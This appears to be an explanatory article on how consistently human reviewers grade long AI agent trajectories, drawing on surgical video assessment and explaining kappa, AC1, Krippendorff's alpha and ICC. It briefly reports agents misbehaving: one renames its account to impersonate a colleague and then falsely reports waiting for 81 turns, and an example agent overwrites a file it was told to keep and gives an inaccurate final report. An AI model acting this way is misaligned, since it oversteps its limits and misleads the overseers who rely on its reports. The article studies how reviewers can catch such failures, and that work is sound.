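# How reliably can human reviewers grade long AI agent trajectories?

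## Surgical videos and agent trajectories as things to grade

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run code, edit files, open web pages or send messages. It takes an action, reads the result and chooses the next action, often for a long time with nobody watching. Researchers call the full ordered record of a run a trajectory (some papers use "trace" or "transcript"). It contains the agent's stated reasoning, its actions, the outputs of its tools and its final answer. A step is one action together with its result.

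People read trajectories to score agents on benchmarks, to choose runs for training a new model, or to find out what an agent did to someone's files. A reviewer may have to read several hundred steps and then judge whether the agent succeeded, where it made mistakes, and whether it did anything unsafe. Few studies have examined how consistent or correct these judgments are.

Surgeons have graded operations on written scales since the 1990s, and in research they now mostly do so from video, which can run for hours. The task looks similar to grading agent trajectories, but how much of what surgeons learned applies to agents depends on how alike the videos and trajectories are.

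### What a trajectory contains

Suppose a user asks an agent to remove duplicate customers from a file, save the result as a new file without changing the original, and report how many customers remain. The run might go as follows.

| Step | Stated reasoning | Action | What came back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I should look at the file first. | Opens the customer file | 5,000 rows with name, email and phone; 250 rows have no email |
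| 2 | Two rows with the same email are the same customer. | Deletes every row whose email repeats an earlier one | 4,611 rows left |
| 3 | I will save the cleaned list. | Writes the list to the customer file | File saved |
| 4 | I should check the result. | Counts repeated emails | 0 |
| Final answer | | Reports 389 duplicates removed and 4,611 customers remaining | |

The deletion treated 250 blank emails as one email repeated 250 times, so it removed 249 real customers along with 140 true duplicates. Step 3 also overwrote the file that the user wanted to keep. Both are silent errors, meaning mistakes that produce no visible failure. The check in step 4 could not catch the first one because it relies on the same assumption about blank emails. Most careful reviewers would find that error in a four-step run. In a run of four hundred steps, it could be harder to find because the remark about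 missing emails might appear many screens above the deletion.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) formalises the idea by writing a trajectory as an alternating sequence x₀, a₀, o₁, x₁, …, a_{T−1}, o_T, x_T. Each a is an action, each o is the result the agent observed, and each x is the state of the agent and its surroundings, which the agent and the reviewer see only in part. A task comes with a test G of the final state, a set of conditions that must hold throughout, a set of authorised actions and a budget. The agent completes the task if G(x_T) holds. It completes the task compliantly only if every action was also authorised and the conditions held throughout. If the agent in the example had produced a correct list but overwritten the original, it could have completed the task without doing so compliantly.

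*Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) has the best current figures on length, drawn from 13.5 million sessions of GitHub Copilot's coding agent in one week of June 2026. The median session contained 13 tool calls and lasted 4.2 minutes. One session in ten, or more than a million in total, contained more than 111 tool calls, and one in ten lasted about three hours or longer. Trajectories of several hundred steps are therefore a minority. A session can include several requests from the user, and the median for a single request was four tool calls, with a 90th percentile of 21.

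Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows the same lopsided pattern in Claude Code, its coding agent, which worked for about 45 seconds on the median turn and over 45 minutes on the longest one in a thousand. Running time is a poor guide to difficulty because a more capable model may finish the same work sooner. Step count is also a poor guide because, as Wang and colleagues point out, repeated failures can stretch a task of twenty operations to eighty.

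The trajectories that researchers grade tend to be longer than the median session. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) uses 2,518 trajectories that average between 10 and 33 steps, depending on the benchmark, with a maximum of about 200. Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHorizon*, collected recordings of desktop computer work with a median length of 121 steps. Humans performed those tasks, so the recordings show how long such work is but not how agents do it.

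### How surgeons grade operations on video

In keyhole (laparoscopic) and robotic surgery, the surgeon works from a camera image, which can be saved for an expert elsewhere to grade later. *Video-based tools for surgical quality assessment of technical skills in laparoscopic procedures* (Grüter, Van Lieshout et al., 2023) found 41 grading tools in 55 studies. The tools' intended uses include training, certification, quality improvement and clinical trials, where a new technique can look bad merely because the surgeons had not mastered it.

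The reviewers are usually experienced surgeons, though some studies use trained observers or crowd workers, who are anonymous non-experts recruited and paid online and given brief training. In Japan, surgeons who want certification in keyhole surgery submit unedited, anonymous videos, and two or more appointed experts judge them. Only 20 to 30 percent of candidates pass each year, according to *Impact of the endoscopic surgical skill qualification system on conversion to laparotomy*. The British ROMIO trial of operations on the oesophagus asked joining surgeons for two videos each. *Development and application of quality assurance methods for interventions* records that about half of the 62 usable videos had a single assessor, so even a high-stakes video may get only one reviewer. *An Australian perspective of using video for the assessment of laparoscopic surgery* notes that video assessment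 is still not a fundamental part of formal training programmes.

Reviewers grade with a rubric, which is a written scale or checklist. Surgery has three main families of rubrics. One family, global scales, describes general qualities of technique that apply to almost any operation. Most global scales derive from OSATS, the Objective Structured Assessment of Technical Skill. *Objective structured assessment of technical skill (OSATS) for surgical residents* (1997) tested it on twenty trainees, using a checklist, a global rating form and a pass/fail judgment side by side. GOALS adapts the approach to keyhole surgery and GEARS to robotic surgery.

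In *Global evaluative assessment of robotic skills*, Goh, Goldfarb and colleagues (2012) built GEARS with expert robotic surgeons by breaking robotic operations down into their basic elements. It has six items, each scored from 1 to 5. Reviewers of video normally drop the autonomy item, which leaves five items and a total between 5 and 25. Kelly, Nash and colleagues (2020) explain in *Temporal variability of surgical technical skill perception in real robotic surgery* that video alone cannot show how independently a surgeon worked. Shortened versions of the descriptions that anchor the scores are below.

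| Item | Score 1 | Score 3 | Score 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth perception | Constantly overshoots, slow to correct | Sometimes overshoots or misses, corrects quickly | Steers instruments accurately to the target |
| Bimanual dexterity | Uses one hand and ignores the other | Uses both hands, but not to best effect together | Both hands complement each other and expose the tissue well |
| Efficiency | Many uncertain movements, or persists without progress | Slow, but planned and fairly organised | Confident, safe and fluid |
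| Force sensitivity | Tears tissue, injures nearby structures, often breaks sutures | Minor damage to nearby tissue, rarely breaks a suture | Right tension, negligible injury, no broken sutures |
| Robotic control | Poor view or hand position, or repeated collisions, even with guidance | View sometimes poor, occasional collisions | Positions camera and hands well unaided, few collisions |

Scores 2 and 4 have no written descriptions, so the reviewer assigns them by intuition. No item covers whether the operation achieved its purpose.

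Procedure-specific tools tie the grade to the stages of one operation. Ketel, Klarenbeek and colleagues (2023), in *Crowd-sourced and expert video assessment in minimally invasive esophagectomy*, used one for the keyhole removal of the oesophagus. It splits the operation into eight phases, each a stretch of video with one sub-goal, such as freeing the lymph nodes or joining the remaining ends. For each phase, the reviewer scores exposure, execution, adverse events and the quality of the end product from 1 to 4, which makes 32 judgments per operation. Reviewers need to know what each phase should look like to use such a tool, and the study did not give it to its crowd workers.

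Some reviewers count errors instead of rating their overall impression. The best known method, OCHRA (Observational Clinical Human Reliability Analysis), derives from techniques used to study human error in nuclear power and aviation. The reviewer watches an unedited video, logs each technical error, and marks whether it had consequences. Tang and Cuschieri (2020), in *Objective assessment of surgical operative performance by observational clinical human reliability analysis*, counted 7,869 errors with consequences across 719 operations, an average of about eleven per operation. Reviewers can also use the log to find "hazard zones", the parts of an operation where such errors are concentrated. Tang and Cuschieri attribute the method's low uptake to the labour it requires.

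Surgeons have not settled on one of these. Ketel and colleagues describe procedure-specific tools as the current gold standard, but Mainwaring, Guidozzi and colleagues (2026) reviewed sixty studies of gallbladder removal in *Objective technical skills assessment in laparoscopic cholecystectomy* and concluded that no tool qualified as the gold standard.

### Where the two tasks match and where they part

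Surgical videos and agent trajectories are both long, and grading them takes a lot of skilled reviewers' time. The operations in Ketel and colleagues' study lasted three and a half hours on average, and nine experts needed three and a half months to review about 72 hours of video. In *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), reviewers with experience in software engineering and debugging took 30 to 40 minutes to mark the errors in one trajectory. A narrower question takes less time. The reviewers in Lù and colleagues' study, who checked whether a recording satisfied a given instruction, spent 212.5 hours on 850 items, or 15 minutes each.

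Both records are also uneven, in that few moments have much effect on the outcome. Tang and Cuschieri report that when a group of surgeons graded the adverse events in 217 hours of rectal surgery, 97 percent had no consequence or needed only a minor correction, and about 2.5 percent were serious. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was kept. The agent renamed the account it was logged in with to "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Of the 201 events in the log, only renaming the account and sending the message changed anything outside the agent.

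Surgical videos are less like agent trajectories in how the evidence is spread. Skill shows throughout an operation. *2D versus 3D laparoscopic total mesorectal excision* analysed 380 hours of surgery, in which reviewers found an error about every 17 minutes, across every phase, and the surgeon's technique was visible between errors. A reviewer whose attention lapses for ten minutes therefore misses only a small part of the evidence. An agent's failure, however, may occur in a single step. Lù and colleagues show a 115-step recording of a logo design, again made by a human, in which a pentagon was used instead of the required triangle. The recolouring and export afterwards are fine and the logo looks finished, so a reviewer who averaged impressions over the recording would give it a good mark.

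This is a difference of degree, since a surgeon can also ruin an operation with one cut. But global rating scales are designed to average over a whole performance, so findings about their reliability in surgery are only loosely relevant to finding one bad step in a trajectory.

Agent trajectories are easier to review than surgical videos in other ways. Most are text, so a reviewer can search them for every command that deletes something, which no one can do with raw video. Trajectories made of screenshots lose much of this advantage. A reviewer can also repeat a step on a copy of the starting state, if one exists; in the customer example, step 3 destroyed it. Rerunning the whole agent is less informative because the model writes new requests each time and may take a different path.

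A program can often check the end state of an agent's task. Lù and colleagues describe benchmarks that use scripts to inspect a database record, the contents of a file or the address of the final web page. This works less well when a task has several acceptable results, such as designing a logo or making a spreadsheet whose rows can be in any order. The nearest equivalent in surgery is the patient's outcome, which emerges later and depends on the patient's health as well as the surgeon.

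Despite these advantages, a trajectory has a weakness as a record because the agent writes part of it. A camera films the surgeon's hands whatever the surgeon believes about the operation, even if the surgeon chooses where to point it. An agent writes its own stated reasoning and final report, and both can be wrong about what the tool outputs show. Wang and colleagues scanned 58 failed runs of one multi-agent system and found that in 26 of them a content filter had stopped the coordinating agent, after which the surrounding software issued a final answer that no agent had produced. A reviewer who reads mainly the prose of a trajectory is reading claims about the run, and has to check them against the tool outputs.

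### Four different grading questions

"Grade this run" can mean four things, and people may agree well on one and badly on another.

An outcome verdict is a judgment of whether the run succeeded. The surgical equivalent is a pass or fail on an examination. For the customer file, the verdict is failure. A quality score, such as a GEARS score, measures how well the agent or surgeon worked. It can differ from the verdict because an agent may make many mistakes over eighty steps and still reach a correct result.

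The location of an error is the step where something went wrong, but that step can be ambiguous. In the run with the renamed account, a reviewer could point to the decision to rename it, the message sent to the wrong person, or the long wait in which the failure became visible. Wang and colleagues therefore record the origin of a fault separately from its symptom. A trajectory may also contain several errors. The reviewers for Deshpande and colleagues marked 841 errors in 148 trajectories, recording the location, category, supporting evidence and impact of each.

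That last entry, which they graded low, medium or high, measures severity, or how much harm the error did or could have done. The verdict on a run doesn't necessarily determine how severe its errors are. Lù and colleagues use a separate label for runs that reach the intended goal but cause harm or risk on the way. In the customer example, losing 249 customers from a list would be a nuisance if the original file still existed, but overwriting the original makes the loss permanent.

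Surgical research has mostly studied quality scores, and only six of the 55 studies that Grüter and colleagues reviewed used error counts. The usual questions about agents concern verdicts and locations. Surgical results therefore apply most directly to agents when the question is the same, and applying them to a different question requires further argument.

Answers to each of the four questions can be more or less reliable and more or less valid. Reliability is how far a grade stays the same when something irrelevant changes, such as the reviewer or the day. Agreement between different reviewers is called inter-rater reliability, and a reviewer's agreement with their own earlier grade is called test–retest reliability. Validity is how far a grade reflects what it should measure, such as a surgeon's real skill or an agent's real success. Grades can be reliable but not valid, as when two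 reviewers both trust the false final message about the customer file and give the same wrong grade.

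## How agreement between reviewers is measured

Researchers usually summarise agreement between reviewers in a coefficient, a number that reaches 1 when all the grades match. Many coefficients exist, and ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark warn in *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability* that the label for one set of ratings can range from "poor" to "almost perfect" depending on which is used. A researcher who wants to defend a rating method can therefore pick a coefficient that makes it look good. The choice should depend on whether the grade is a yes-or-no verdict, a marked step, a severity level or a numerical score.

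### Verdicts: raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Suppose two reviewers read the same 200 trajectories and flag those in which the agent did something unsafe. Each flags 10, and they have 5 flags in common.

| | B flags | B does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flags | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| A does not flag | 5 | 185 | 190 |
| Total | 10 | 190 | 200 |

Raw agreement is the share of items that both reviewers graded the same way. In this example it is (5 + 185)/200, or 95 percent. Two reviewers who each flagged 10 trajectories at random would still agree on 90.5 percent of the 200 trajectories on average. The chance that both flag a given trajectory would be 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, and the chance that neither does would be 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, which add up to 0.905.

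Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With pₒ for the observed agreement and pₑ for the agreement expected by chance,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

The numerator is how much the reviewers' agreement exceeds chance, and the denominator is the most it could exceed chance. In the example, κ = (0.95 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905) = 0.47. A kappa of 0 means the reviewers agree as often as expected by chance, and a negative kappa means they agree less often.

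Now suppose each reviewer flags 100 of the 200 trajectories and they again disagree on 10. Raw agreement is still 95 percent, but chance agreement is only 50 percent, and kappa rises to 0.90.

The lower figure is also very imprecise. If the reviewers had shared six flags instead of five, kappa would be 0.58, and with four it would be 0.37. Although each reviewer read 200 trajectories, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 0.20 to 0.75, because nearly all the information about agreement on unsafe runs comes from the 15 runs that at least one reviewer flagged.

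### The dispute over rare categories

Many researchers think a kappa of 0.47 is unfair to reviewers who agreed 95 percent of the time. De Vet, Mokkink and colleagues (2013), in *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ*, make the case with numbers modelled on a study of arthritis. Two rheumatologists judge from X-rays whether joint damage has progressed in 46 patients. They agree on 38 patients in each of two readings, one with the X-rays in chronological order and one with them in random order. Kappa is 0.45 for the chronological reading, where they find progression in 80 percent of patients, and 0.63 for the random reading, where they find it in 37 percent.

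De Vet and colleagues argue that kappa answers a question that doctors seldom ask. A doctor wants to know whether a colleague would reach the same diagnosis for this patient, and how varied the other patients were has no bearing on that. They recommend calculating agreement for each answer separately. If a is the number of items that both reviewers flagged, d the number that neither did, and b and c the numbers that only one did, then

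positive agreement = 2a / (2a + b + c)

negative agreement = 2d / (2d + b + c)

For the 200 trajectories, positive agreement is 10/20 = 50 percent and negative agreement is 370/380 = 97 percent. So if one reviewer flags a trajectory, there is a 50 percent chance that the other flagged it too. That figure is more useful to someone who has to act on the flags than the raw agreement of 95 percent or the kappa of 0.47.

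Another objection is that the formula for pₑ assumes that reviewers guess on every item. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* explains that two experts may put most cases in the same category because most cases belong there, and kappa gives them no credit for recognising this.

Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, defend kappa's lower values when a category is rare. High raw agreement is almost guaranteed in that case, so a coefficient that corrects for chance should be lower. For example, two reviewers who each flag 5 percent of trajectories can disagree on at most 10 percent of them, so their raw agreement is at least 90 percent even if they never flag the same one.

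They mainly criticize Gwet's AC1, a popular replacement for kappa that uses the same formula but replaces pₑ with 2π(1 − π), where π is the average flagging rate. For the 200 trajectories, AC1 is 0.94. But if the two reviewers had flagged none of the same trajectories, AC1 would still be 0.89, while kappa would be −0.05. An AC1 near 0.9 is therefore no evidence that reviewers can find the same unsafe trajectories.

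There is also a practical reason to keep kappa. According to *A Reappraisal of the Kappa Coefficient*, under some conditions it can indicate how much random misclassification weakens a statistical association. That would matter to someone using the flags to find out which kinds of task lead to unsafe behaviour.

Positive agreement also has a weakness: it doesn't correct for chance. Two reviewers who each flagged half of all trajectories at random would reach about 50 percent positive agreement, while two who flagged 5 percent at random would reach only about 5 percent. The 50 percent in the example is therefore well above chance, but readers can tell this only if they know how often the reviewers flagged trajectories. It is safest to report the four counts, from which readers can calculate all of these figures.

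Kappas from different collections of trajectories are hard to compare for the same reason. Even with equally careful reviewers, kappa can be much higher on a benchmark where agents fail half the time than on one where they rarely fail. In *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025) advise against comparing kappas across studies except in broad terms.

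### Error locations: span overlap

When reviewers locate an error, they mark a step or a span of several steps and leave most of the trajectory unmarked. Suppose one reviewer marks steps 41 to 50 of a 200-step trajectory and another marks steps 46 to 55. Each marks 10 steps, and 5 of those steps are marked by both, so the counts are the same as in the table above, with steps in place of trajectories. Raw agreement is 95 percent and positive agreement is 50 percent.

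If the reviewers had made the same marks on a 2,000-step trajectory, raw agreement would have been 99.5 percent, although they would have agreed no better about where the error was. Positive agreement would have stayed at 50 percent because its formula leaves out the steps that neither reviewer marked. This makes it a good measure of overlap, and researchers who use it that way usually call it the Dice coefficient or the F1 score. Some use intersection over union instead, which divides the number of steps both reviewers marked by the number that at least one of them marked. For the same two spans, this is 5/15, or 33 percent.

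Surgical researchers also use Dice for outlines drawn on images. Gao, Hao and colleagues (2026) had two surgeons trace blood vessels in 2,720 images from keyhole rectal operations for *Deep learning-assisted near-real-time identification of the inferior mesenteric artery and vein*. If the Dice coefficient for an image was at least 0.85, they combined the two outlines. Otherwise, a more senior surgeon watched that part of the video and decided. A team marking errors in trajectories could use a similar rule to decide which spans need a third reviewer.

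Overlap can be too strict for agent errors, however. If one reviewer marks an error's origin and another marks its first visible symptom, the overlap is zero even though both have found the same mistake, so reviewers need to know beforehand which to mark. Researchers can also count marks within a few steps of each other as a match, or report the distance between them. When a trajectory contains several errors, they need a rule for pairing one reviewer's marks with the other's.

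*The preliminary stage in developing an artificial intelligence algorithm* shows that a kappa for a whole recording can hide serious disagreement about one part of it, which is why distance is also worth reporting. Nine people divided three videos of wrist-fracture surgery into phases, and the study used one person's annotations as the reference for the other eight. Kappa was 87, 94 and 100 percent for the three videos. But in the video with 94 percent, the F1 score for one optional stage, in which the surgeon repositions the metal plate, was only 54.8 percent. In the video with 87 percent, the annotators' start times for the phase in which the surgeon checks the result differed from the reference by an average of three and a half minutes.

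### Severity levels: weighted kappa

Ordinary kappa counts every disagreement equally. That is reasonable for categories without an order, such as types of error, but a reviewer who calls an error "medium" is closer to one who calls it "high" than a reviewer who calls it "low" is. Weighted kappa takes the distance into account:

κ_w = 1 − (Σ w_ij p_ij) / (Σ w_ij e_ij)

Here p_ij is the share of items that one reviewer put in category i and the other in category j, e_ij is the share expected by chance, and w_ij is the penalty for that combination. The penalty is 0 when the categories match. With linear weights, it is proportional to how many levels apart the two grades are. With quadratic weights, it is proportional to the square of that number, so the penalty for confusing low with high is four times the penalty for confusing low with medium.

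Suppose two reviewers grade the severity of 100 errors. Each calls 40 low, 40 medium and 20 high, and they agree on 70. Ordinary kappa is 0.53 whichever levels the 30 disagreements are between. Quadratic kappa is 0.73 if all 30 are between neighbouring levels, but −0.07 if all 30 are between low and high. In the second case, the grades are too unreliable to use for deciding which errors to deal with first.

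Choosing the weights means deciding which mistakes matter, so researchers should do it before seeing the results. Quadratic weights are often sensible for severity. But if the grade were used only to decide whether to wake an engineer for "high" errors, it would be better to merge low and medium and treat the grade as a verdict.

### Several reviewers and missing grades: Krippendorff's alpha

Cohen's kappa compares two reviewers who have graded all the same items. Large grading projects seldom work like that, since trajectories are long and each reviewer sees only some of them. Krippendorff's alpha suits such projects. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it through disagreement instead of agreement:

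α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average disagreement between grades that different reviewers gave to the same trajectory. Dₑ is the average disagreement between any two grades in the collection, whether or not they are for the same trajectory. Alpha is 0 when Dₒ equals Dₑ, which means that reviewers' grades for the same trajectory differ as much as grades picked at random from the collection.

To calculate Krippendorff's alpha, the researcher chooses how to measure the disagreement between two grades. For verdicts, the disagreement is 0 if they match and 1 if they do not. For numerical scores, it can be the squared difference, as in *krippendorffsalpha*, a package for the statistics program R. In another paper, Krippendorff extends alpha to cases where reviewers decide where each unit starts and ends, as they do when they mark error spans.

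For the two reviewers and 200 trajectories, Dₒ is 10/200 = 0.05. The reviewers gave 400 grades in total, 20 of them flags, and two grades drawn at random from the 400 differ with probability 0.0952. Alpha is therefore 0.475, almost the same as kappa, and like kappa it falls when a category is rare. Geijer and colleagues add that alpha does not distinguish systematic bias from random error. If one reviewer flags far more than the others, alpha will be low, but the researcher has to compare the reviewers' flag rates to find out why.

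Fleiss' kappa is another option for more than two reviewers. Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*, describe it and Krippendorff's alpha as the most flexible measures for unordered categories. Fleiss' kappa ignores the order of severity levels, and Geijer and colleagues consider it unsuitable when grades are missing.

Agreement is also harder to measure when one step belongs to two error categories, such as a wrong tool call that breaks a rule. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* generalises Fleiss' kappa to reviewers who give an item several labels, and advises checking agreement for each category separately. Otherwise, good agreement on common errors can hide poor agreement on a rare and dangerous one.

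### Quality scores: the intraclass correlation

For a numerical score such as a GEARS total, reviewers rarely match exactly, and how close they come matters more. The usual coefficient is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between the items. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, write the score that reviewer j gives to item i as a sum:

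x_ij = μ + r_i + c_j + v_ij

The overall average is μ, and r_i is how far the item truly lies above or below it. The reviewer's general leniency or severity is c_j. Everything else goes into v_ij, including lapses of attention and a reviewer's dislike of one particular agent's style. If σ_r², σ_c² and σ_v² are the variances of these three terms, there are two ways to define the ICC:

consistency: σ_r² / (σ_r² + σ_v²)

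absolute agreement: σ_r² / (σ_r² + σ_c² + σ_v²)

The consistency and absolute-agreement ICCs differ only in whether a reviewer's severity counts as error. Suppose one reviewer scores five runs 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20, and another scores them 8, 10, 12, 14 and 16. The order and the gaps between runs are the same, so the consistency ICC is 1. The estimated variance is 10 for runs and 8 for reviewers, so the absolute-agreement ICC is 10/(10 + 8), or about 0.56.

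Consistency is enough if the same reviewers grade every run and the scores are only used to pick the best runs, since a severe reviewer lowers all the scores alike. Absolute agreement is needed if there is a pass mark. It is also needed if reviewers divide the runs between them, since a run could then rank low just because a severe reviewer graded it.

Liljequist and colleagues recommend reporting both the consistency ICC and the absolute-agreement ICC when reviewers show systematic bias. A consistency ICC well above the absolute-agreement ICC is a sign of such bias, where a reviewer is consistently too harsh or too lenient. This is one of the easier problems to correct, because a project can adjust the reviewer's scores by a few points or retrain the reviewer, while a large residual variance (σ_v²) has no such simple remedy.

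Papers abbreviate the names of the different forms. ICC(2,1) and ICC(A,1) both mean absolute agreement for one reviewer, and ICC(3,1) and ICC(C,1) mean consistency for one reviewer. A k in place of the 1 means the figure applies to the average of k reviewers. *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research* (Koo and Li, 2016) lists ten forms, some of which give the same number but support different conclusions. A "mixed" model describes only the reviewers in the study, while a "random" model treats them as a sample from a larger pool. Ten Hove and colleagues argue that the "random" reading is almost always the right one. Anyone who plans to hire new reviewers for later trajectories needs that reading.

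### How many reviewers to average

An average of several scores is more reliable than one score, and a short derivation shows by how much. Let σ_e² be the variance of one reviewer's errors. The reliability of a single reviewer is then

ρ₁ = σ_r² / (σ_r² + σ_e²)

If k reviewers grade the same run and somebody averages their scores, the true quality of the run stays the same, but the errors partly cancel. Provided that the errors are independent, the variance of the averaged error is σ_e²/k, so

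ρ_k = σ_r² / (σ_r² + σ_e²/k)

Multiplying the top and bottom by k, and then dividing both by σ_r² + σ_e², gives the Spearman–Brown formula:

ρ_k = kρ₁ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ₁)

Solving it for k shows how many reviewers a target requires:

k = ρ_k(1 − ρ₁) / (ρ₁(1 − ρ_k))

With a single-reviewer reliability of 0.40 and a target of 0.80, k = (0.80 × 0.60)/(0.40 × 0.20) = 6.

| Reviewers averaged | Reliability of the average |
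|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 0.80 |
| 14 | 0.90 |

The second reviewer adds 0.17, but going from 0.80 to 0.90 takes eight more people.

Results from the study by Gao and colleagues can be used to check the formula's arithmetic. In addition to the vessel-tracing task, 20 surgeons watched 10 short videos in which an AI system had coloured in two blood vessels, and rated how accurate the colouring looked from 0 to 4. The absolute-agreement ICC was 0.806 for one surgeon and 0.988 for the average of all 20. The formula gives (20 × 0.806)/(1 + 19 × 0.806) = 0.988. This match confirms only the arithmetic, because both ICCs come from the same estimated variances. The surgeons were also rating software, so the result does not show how well they would agree about a colleague's skill.

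The interval around the single-surgeon ICC of 0.806 ran from 0.49 to 1.00, which Gao and colleagues attribute to the small number of videos. More surgeons would have done little to narrow it, because an ICC depends on how much the videos differ, and ten videos give a poor estimate of that. This uncertainty matters for planning, since one surgeon is enough to reach a reliability of 0.80 if the true ICC is 0.806, but five are needed if it is 0.49.

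The average of many reviewers' ratings can be very reliable even when each reviewer's own ratings are not. In *Measuring how motivation affects information quality assessment*, one group of 265 people rated six items for accuracy, and the ICC was 0.31 for a single person and 0.99 for the group's average. Koo and Li's rule is to report the ICC that matches how the ratings will be used. If one person will grade each trajectory, that is the single-reviewer ICC, however many people took part in the study.

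The formula's weak point is its assumption that errors are independent. When most reviewers believe the same false final report, averaging their scores does not remove the error. The ICC does not show the problem either, because an error that all reviewers share looks like a real difference between runs. Generalizability theory extends the same calculation to other sources of error, such as the choice of task and the day of the review, but it also cannot identify an error that all reviewers share.

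### Why a narrow range of quality lowers the coefficient

Because σ_r² appears in every ICC, the value of an ICC depends on the items as much as on the reviewers. De Vet and colleagues illustrate this with weighing scales that are off by half a kilogram. The error is trivial for adults, who weigh from about 50 to over 100 kilograms, so reliability is high. The same scales are unsuitable for newborn babies, who weigh between 1.5 and 5 kilograms.

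Suppose a reviewer's errors on a surgical rating scale have a standard deviation of 2 points. In a group that mixes beginners with experts, true skill might have a standard deviation of 4 points, which gives an ICC of 16/(16 + 4) = 0.80. In a group of experts only, the standard deviation of true skill might be 1 point, which gives an ICC of 1/(1 + 4) = 0.20. The ICC is lower even though the reviewer is equally accurate in both groups, an effect statisticians call restriction of range.

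Researchers can therefore raise an ICC without improving their reviewers, simply by adding a few runs in which the agent crashed immediately. Koo and Li recommend at least 30 varied items and at least three reviewers, which is good advice as long as the items are about as varied as those the reviewers will later grade. The standard error of measurement, the square root of σ_e², is useful to report alongside the ICC because it is in the units of the scale. It is 2 points in both surgical groups.

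A low coefficient can be informative even when it results from restriction of range. If the task is to choose between two good agents, an ICC of 0.20 accurately shows that a single reviewer can hardly tell their runs apart.

Kappa has the same property, and researchers sometimes rely on it too heavily to explain low values. *Digital Tooth Colour Acquisition* compared two devices that measure tooth colour and found a kappa close to zero for one of the measurements. It attributes this to most of the teeth falling within a narrow range of light shades. But the devices matched exactly on only a quarter of the teeth, and coefficients less sensitive to the narrow range still showed only slight to fair agreement. The low kappa is probably due partly to the narrow range and partly to real disagreement between the devices.

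### Why "substantial" means little

Papers often translate coefficients into words. For kappa, most use a scale by Landis and Koch, in which 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged these divisions were arbitrary. For the ICC, Koo and Li suggest "poor" below 0.5, "moderate" up to 0.75, "good" up to 0.9 and "excellent" above that.

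The two scales can give different labels to the same grades. In the severity example with disagreements only between neighbouring levels, quadratic kappa was 0.73. Coding low, medium and high as 1, 2 and 3 and calculating an absolute-agreement ICC also gives 0.73. That value is "substantial" on the kappa scale but "moderate" on the ICC scale.

Researchers also apply labels such as "moderate" and "substantial" to coefficients the labels weren't designed for. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* reports a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757 for the same pair of raters and the same diagnoses, which changes their agreement from "moderate" to "substantial". Vach and Gerke object to applying kappa's labels to AC1 because AC1 is usually higher than kappa. The wrist-surgery study found no threshold for F1 scores in the literature, so it used kappa's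 threshold of 81 percent. *SUST Bangla Emotional Speech Corpus (SUBESCO)* misattributes to Koo and Li a scale on which 0.75 and above is "excellent", and then calls its own ICC of 0.751 "good".

Labels such as "good" also hide uncertainty. Gao and colleagues call their result of 0.806 "good", but Koo and Li advise applying these labels to the whole confidence interval, so an interval from 0.49 to 1.00 would be described as "poor" to "excellent".

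How high a coefficient needs to be depends on what the grades are for, as Liljequist and colleagues say. A reliability of 0.50 may be enough to compare the average quality of two agents over hundreds of runs, because random errors largely cancel, but one reviewer's score would then be a poor basis for deciding whether a particular run was safe.

### What a report of agreement has to state

In *Intraclass correlation coefficients* (2017), Koo and Li criticize many health studies for giving too few details about their ICCs for readers to interpret them. They ask researchers to name the software and the exact form of the coefficient, and to give the confidence interval with the estimate. When reviewers assign categories, the counts in each category are just as important to report. In *LPS-BENCH*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) report that two reviewers, choosing among three labels, agreed on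 210 of 216 agent trajectories. This 97 percent agreement would give a kappa of about 0.96 if the labels were equally common, but about 0.71 if one label covered 95 percent of the trajectories and the other two shared the rest equally.

Readers also need to know how the researchers chose the items, who the reviewers were, and whether they worked independently. Reviewers who discuss difficult cases before submitting their grades will agree more, but some of that agreement comes from the discussion. If the final grade will be an average or a majority vote, the report should give the agreement between individual reviewers as well. For error locations, it should state the overlap formula and what counted as a match.

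An adequate report on the 200 trajectories could be as short as this: "Two software engineers independently checked 200 trajectories, drawn at random from one month's runs, for unsafe actions. Both flagged the same 5, each flagged 5 more that the other did not, and neither flagged the remaining 185 (Cohen's kappa 0.47, 95 percent interval 0.20 to 0.75)."

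## How consistently surgeons rate operation videos

Surgeons' agreement about operation videos ranges from almost none to almost perfect. The lowest figures come from *Crowdsourced Assessment of Ureteroscopy with Laser Lithotripsy Video Feed Does Not Correlate* (Conti, Brubaker and colleagues, 2018), in which five specialists rated 30 videos of residents (surgeons in training) breaking up kidney stones with a laser through a ureteroscope, a thin flexible camera that reaches the kidney through the bladder. The ICC was below 0.30 for every item on the scale and below 0.001 for the overall score, so one specialist's score for a video barely helped predict another's. By the Spearman–Brown formula, a project with a single-reviewer reliability of 0.001 would have to average the scores of about 4,000 specialists to reach a reliability of 0.80.

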